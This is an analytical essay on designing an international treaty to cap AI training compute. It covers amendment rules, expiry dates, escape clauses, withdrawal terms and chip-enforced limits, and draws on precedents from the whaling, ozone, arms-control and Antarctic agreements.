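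Scher and colleagues would restrict research instead, and let larger training runs use only approved techniques. They point out that progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary gains. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research. He rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can't make researchers forget a better method, though they can still find and register hidden chips years later.

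Better methods may not help both countries equally. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. If one country's companies kept a large advantage in methods, they could keep improving their models under the cap while their rivals fell behind. The country with worse methods would then have a strong reason to ask for more compute, even if the other was content to keep the cap unchanged.

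## Design choices that make a cap harder to raise

People who draft a compute treaty can't control what governments will want when training reaches the cap, but they can decide whose consent a government needs to raise it, what happens if talks fail, and what a government gives up by leaving. If the cap is nearly impossible to change, a government that badly wants more compute has a reason to leave the treaty. But if it is easy to change, the parties will probably raise it whenever developers ask, as American officials did with the limit on exported computers.

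### Who has to agree to an increase

The strictest rule is unanimity. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have an Executive Council run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body could change the training thresholds, but either government could veto the change. Both governments would also have to approve amendments to the treaty itself, while other parties could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues argue that this protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them.

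A government may have a veto but be in too weak a position to use it. All 30 parties to the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe had a veto, and they still loosened Russia's flank limits because the alternatives looked worse. The draft also lets the technical body authorise runs above the threshold for particular purposes, such as medical technology or safety evaluations. Either government could veto an exception too, but might find it easier to accept than a higher threshold.

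A supermajority rule can keep a cap from being raised, as it has with whaling. Under the 1946 whaling treaty, changing a catch limit takes three quarters of the votes. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero, starting in the 1985–86 season. Some members have wanted higher limits ever since but have never won enough votes, so the limits have stayed at zero for four decades, even though they restricted whaling from the start.

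The countries that most wanted to hunt whales found ways out of the ban on commercial whaling. Norway had objected to the ban, which the treaty allowed, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan lost another vote in 2018, left the commission and resumed commercial whaling the next year. The ban still achieved a great deal, since whalers now catch a small fraction of what they caught in the 1960s. But a treaty between two powers would end if either one left.

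Some proposals give the decision to experts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would require audits of models above a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it. They could also have a model's development paused if they found the risk unacceptable. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose convening an expert panel regularly and cite the European Union, where the Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law.

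Experts can act faster than a treaty conference. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. But the institutes belong to governments, and the recommended provisions include no voting rule for settling disagreements among the institutes. If the American institute wanted a higher threshold and the Chinese one refused, the two governments would probably have to settle it themselves.

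### What happens if nobody acts

The default is the rule that applies if the parties decide nothing. A standing cap stays in force until they agree on a new number, while an expiring cap lapses unless they renew it.

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces, had an expiry date. It took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without either government having to withdraw. Keeping the limits in force would have required a new agreement between two governments whose relations were very bad.

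Even so, Koremenos (2001) argues in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* that governments use expiry dates when they can't predict how an agreement will divide its benefits. For example, Italy and West Germany resisted a permanent commitment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The parties therefore agreed to hold a conference after 25 years, where a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods, but could not let it lapse at once. In 1995 they made it permanent.

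In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends limiting a compute treaty to five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

Finke rates expiry dates highly for clarity and precedent, but poorly for tracking whether AI has become safer. Developers who expected no renewal could spend the final years preparing for larger runs, and lobbyists would know when to press their case. A five-year term also puts the renewal decision at a bad time for a high cap. If the cap starts at ten times the largest run and the size of run developers want grows fivefold a year, they will want runs about 300 times the cap when the treaty expires.

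### One disagreement under three rules

Suppose the United States leads in AI and wants a higher cap, while China wants to keep the old one. The old cap is worth 10 to each country, in arbitrary units per year. A higher cap is worth 12 to the United States and 7 to China, and having no cap is worth 4 to China. The outcome depends on what having no cap is worth to the United States. In every column of the table, both governments must agree to any change.

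| Value of having no cap to the United States | Standing cap, no right to leave | Expiring cap, no right to leave early | Standing cap, withdrawal on a year's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | old cap stays | probably a higher cap | old cap stays |
| 11 | old cap stays, if the United States obeys it | higher cap | higher cap |
| 13 | old cap stays, if the United States obeys it | no cap after expiry | no cap after a year |

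In the first row, the United States prefers the old cap to no cap, so its threat to withdraw isn't credible and China can safely refuse an increase. With an expiry date, China needs American consent to keep the old cap. Renewing that cap gives the United States 10, while insisting on a higher one gives it 12 if China accepts and 9 if the cap lapses. It does better to insist if it thinks the chance that China will let the cap lapse is below two in three. China gets 7 if it accepts the higher cap. If it refuses, it gets 10 if the United States renews the old cap and 4 if the cap lapses, so it does better to refuse only if it thinks the chance of a lapse is below one in two. China is more likely to give in, though both could misjudge each other and end up without a cap.

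In the second row, the United States prefers a higher cap to no cap, and no cap to the old one. Its threat to leave the treaty or let the cap expire is credible, so China will agree to a higher cap. If the treaty gives no right to leave, China can keep the old cap legally in force, but the United States has a strong motive to break it.

In the last row, the United States would rather have no cap than any cap China might accept, so amendment rules can't save the agreement. A standing cap without a right to leave would still prohibit the larger runs, but only inspections and the threat of punishment would give the United States a reason to obey.

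An expiry date can end a cap even when both parties prefer it to having no cap. A right to leave is less damaging because it changes the outcome only when a government would actually be better off outside the agreement.

### Easy to lower, hard to raise

A standing cap becomes less restrictive every year as training methods improve, a weakness that the example leaves out. A government that likes this trend only has to block any reduction in the cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects some of this loosening to happen during the one or two years it assumes would pass before its agreement comes into force.

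The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, made limits fairly easy to tighten. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. If the parties can't reach consensus on an adjustment to the limits, two thirds of them can adopt one, provided this includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries that vote. The adjustment binds every party about six months later, including those that voted against it, and no legislature has to ratify it. But adding a new chemical to the protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

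The parties used this procedure in 1990 to replace the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for industrial countries. In 2007 they moved up the phase-out of a later group of chemicals by ten years. They have always agreed without a vote, though a country thinking of refusing alone knew that the others could outvote it.

The protocol's rules made tightening quick, but the parties kept wanting it because chemical companies had found substitutes they could sell. Where substitutes were poor, governments sought exemptions. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 that let its farmers use more than a third of their 1991 amount of methyl bromide, a pesticide that the protocol was supposed to have phased out. The exemptions then shrank, and the last American one covered 2016. AI developers have no equally good substitute for compute,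 so they would be more likely to resist reductions than the chemical companies were.

A compute treaty could let either government lower the cap for a limited time, for instance after an accident, but require both to agree to raise it. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar rule. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval.

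Two details weaken the arrangement. It is evidently meant for reductions, but its wording doesn't exclude increases, and 30 days is long enough to train a model above 10^24 FLOP with a thousand H100s. A government that wanted more compute could also end an emergency reduction by withholding approval after 30 days. A permanent reduction would be as hard to get as an increase.

Miotti wrote in 2023 that his thresholds would have to fall over time, and his draft treaty has the parties review them every year. A future agency would adjust the thresholds, and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed, regulators could adjust the threshold to match.

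If a cap is easy to lower, a country with better training methods could demand a cut because that would hurt its rival more than itself, and a rival that foresaw this might never sign. Limiting the size or duration of each cut would ease that fear.

### A schedule fixed in advance

A limit can also be designed to fall unless somebody stops it. The European Union caps the greenhouse gases that its power stations and factories emit. Since 2013, the cap has fallen every year by a fixed percentage of a base amount. The legislation sets no end date for the reductions, so if the EU's institutions can't agree on a change, the cap keeps falling.

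| Years | Annual reduction |
|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 1.74% |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% |
| from 2028 | 4.4% |

Legislators agreed on the faster reductions in 2018 and 2023. For years before the 2018 decision, a recession and other causes had left companies with far more allowances than they needed, so the cap had mostly not constrained them. The 2023 decision is better evidence that governments don't always loosen a cap once it binds. Legislators roughly doubled the pace of reduction that spring, when an allowance cost around 90 euros, close to the record.

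They found some relief elsewhere. In 2023 they agreed to sell some allowances early to pay for replacing Russian gas, and in 2025 to postpone a separate cap on emissions from heating and road fuel by a year.

The emissions cap has supports that a compute cap would lack. A company that needs to emit more can buy allowances from one that needs fewer, and governments earn money from selling them. The member states also share a legislature and a court. If the United States and China let developers trade compute allowances, a company could buy enough to train the kind of model the cap was supposed to prevent.

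Governments could also agree that the cap will fall by default. A cap of 10^27 FLOP that fell by 20 percent a year would stand at about 3.3 × 10^26 after five years. If training efficiency tripled each year, the effective compute available under the cap would still grow 2.4-fold a year instead of threefold. This would be a modest restriction, but a government that wanted more compute would need its rival's consent just to stop the decline.

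### Paying to exceed the cap

A treaty can also let a government exceed a limit temporarily if it accepts a penalty. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) modelled such escape clauses in trade agreements. A leader whose industries unexpectedly demand protection can suspend an obligation, accept the penalty and return to compliance later, instead of breaking the agreement. They conclude that these clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided that using them carries a penalty.

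A treaty that lets governments pay to exceed a compute cap has to set the price within a range. Suppose exceeding the cap for a year is worth 3 to a government in normal times and 9 in an emergency, and the government would lose 7 by leaving the treaty. If the price is 5, it will keep to the cap in normal times and pay to exceed it in an emergency. If the price is 2, it will exceed the cap every year. If the price is 8, it will leave the treaty in an emergency, because it would lose less by leaving than by paying.

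Trade law shows how other countries can penalize a government that departs from an agreed limit. In March 2002, President Bush put tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel, citing the escape clause in world trade rules. The World Trade Organization's judges ruled that the tariffs didn't meet the clause's conditions, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports. Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003, and the United States stayed in the trading system throughout.

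The whaling treaty let any government issue permits to kill whales for research, in whatever numbers it chose. Japan used these permits to catch thousands of whales after 1987, and companies sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research. An exemption for safety research in a compute treaty could become a similar loophole if each government approved its own projects.

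The harder problem for AI is that a model trained during an emergency still exists afterwards, whereas a tariff ends when a government lifts it. If the model gives its owner an advantage worth 6 a year for three years, the total is about 17 when each year is given the usual weight of 0.95 relative to the year before, so a price based on one year's gain would be far too low. The parties could require the owner to delete the model, but they might not find every copy. They could instead let the rival train a model of the same size, much as the naval escalator clause let all parties match a larger ship. That would cancel the advantage, but there would then be two of the models the cap was meant to prevent.

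### Notice and the cost of leaving

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counts more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945 and explains why governments write exit clauses even though these clauses make promises less firm. A government that can leave risks less by joining, so it may accept stricter obligations or sign a treaty it would otherwise refuse. The clause also gives it leverage, because the other parties may change the terms to keep it from leaving.

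Even if a treaty has no exit clause, governments can sometimes leave it. Finke reviews the general law of treaties, which permits withdrawal if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In rare cases, a government can also leave because circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks this might happen if a country outside a compute treaty came close to overtaking its members.

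The published AI proposals differ on nearly all these choices.

| Proposal | Who can change the threshold | If the parties decide nothing | Terms for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | a future international agency | threshold stays | six months' notice, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind it |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | threshold stays | none among the recommended provisions |
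| Scher and colleagues | a technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | threshold stays; emergency changes lapse after 30 days | twelve months' notice after extraordinary events, and loss of AI chips |
| Finke | the parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes | agreement ends after five years | four months' notice after extraordinary events |

Allowing withdrawal from a treaty only after "extraordinary events" does little to keep a government in, because each government decides for itself whether such events have happened. These clauses are common in arms control treaties, and the United States relied on one when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

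The length of the notice period matters more. Finke arrives at four months by imagining that a country outside the treaty suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. About 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in a 2010 study that Finke cites had shorter notice periods. Finke would remove the right to leave if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

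A four-month notice period suits a government that wants to leave. The twelve months that Scher and colleagues propose are better for those that remain, because they have more time to negotiate or to prepare larger runs of their own. In the worked example, the longer period could reduce what the United States gains by leaving from 11 to below 10, and China could then safely refuse an increase. But it also gives the departing country more time to prepare, as Japan did before the naval treaties ended.

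Scher and colleagues rely mainly on penalties to deter countries from leaving. During the notice period, the departing country would have to send its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips to places the Council approved, or permanently disable them. Afterwards, other countries could respond to dangerous AI work there with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond any they readily found in earlier treaties, and that sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT.

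Hardly any government would choose to leave if such penalties worked, but they would probably deter smaller countries much better than the United States and China, the two that could end the agreement. Either of those two would be leaving in order to use its chips, so it would have a strong reason to keep them, and threatening it with air strikes would mean threatening a nuclear power. By Helfer's argument, the penalties might also discourage both from signing.

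### A fifty-year lock

Governments that want a prohibition to last can make it hard to change, as they did with the ban on mining in Antarctica. The Madrid Protocol, signed in 1991, prohibits all mineral activities there except scientific research. It took effect in 1998, and for its first 50 years, every country with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty must agree to any change.

From 2048, any country with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty can call a conference to review the protocol that bans mining in Antarctica, but lifting the ban will still be difficult. A change needs a majority of all parties, including three quarters of the 26 countries that had voting rights in 1991, and then ratification by all 26. The ban also stays in force until a binding system for regulating mining exists, even if every party agrees that it should end.

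The United States would not accept an Antarctic mining ban that one country could preserve forever, and it obtained an exit clause. If a conference adopts a change to the ban and that change hasn't taken effect within three years, any party can withdraw on two years' notice. The earliest possible exit by this route is 2053. A country that wants to leave must first persuade most of the others to adopt a change, which gives it more reason to negotiate than an ordinary right to withdraw would.

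Nobody has yet tested the rules that make the Antarctic mining ban hard to lift, because mining under kilometres of ice in a remote place isn't commercially attractive. The ban is therefore better evidence that governments will sign a long-term restriction that is hard to undo than that they will respect one once it stops them from doing something they want to do.

A fixed compute cap is also poorly suited to such a long lock. Mining will mean much the same in 2048 as it did in 1991, but better training methods could make a cap of 10^27 FLOP nearly useless within a decade. A lock would work better for a compute cap if it lasted only a few years and prevented increases but not reductions. It should start when the treaty takes effect, while few developers want to exceed the cap and agreeing to it requires little sacrifice.

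### Limits built into chips

All these rules depend on governments obeying them, but engineers could build some of them into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips with a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor that checks what the main one is doing. The second processor could enforce a set of rules, and the designers could choose who could change them, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

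Cryptographic signatures would protect the rules. Each government would hold a secret key, and the chips' cap could be raised only by an instruction signed with both keys. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that this could give states a much more lasting say over how others use AI. A government that withdrew from the treaty would still have chips limited to the old cap, and would gain nothing until it broke their protection or made new ones.

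AI chips could be made to need regular licences from several governments, and to stop running if one refused. Scher and colleagues mention this as an option for parties worried about withdrawal from a treaty, along with switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's AI chips. A third option is to put important data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

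If relations broke down, chips with signed rules would keep working under the old cap, while licensed chips would shut down. A country that withdrew would therefore lose much more under licensing. But once hospitals and banks relied on the same chips to run AI, licensing would also let each government threaten the other's economy in an unrelated dispute. Scher and colleagues leave all of these methods out of their draft text. For a high cap, signed rules seem the better choice, because they limit training without threatening ordinary use.

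A limit on the speed of computing clusters could reinforce the cap on total training compute. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Aguirre's proposal forbids clusters faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, and *A Narrow Path* sets the limit at 10^19. A cluster running at Aguirre's limit would take about 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP but more than three years to reach 10^28. Raising the training cap tenfold would then help developers little unless they could also build faster clusters or combine several.

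None of this hardware is ready to enforce a treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that such rules are technically hard to implement, partly because even developers don't fully understand the technology being governed. Early versions of the hardware might also be less secure. A training run uses thousands of chips, so the chips would have to keep a shared count of the compute used that nobody could falsify. Millions of existing chips have no such protection, and a government with physical possession of the new ones could spend years trying to break theirs. A country with its own chip factories could also start making unrestricted chips, although governments might prevent this by spreading the supply chain across countries so that none could make them alone.

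If the United States and China held the only keys, signed rules would stop either from raising the cap alone, but they could still raise it together. They could prevent this by also giving keys to countries that have no frontier developers and would gain little from larger models, so that any increase would need those countries' approval too. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives vetoes only to the countries on the Executive Council, partly because fewer vetoes make the agreement easier to adapt.
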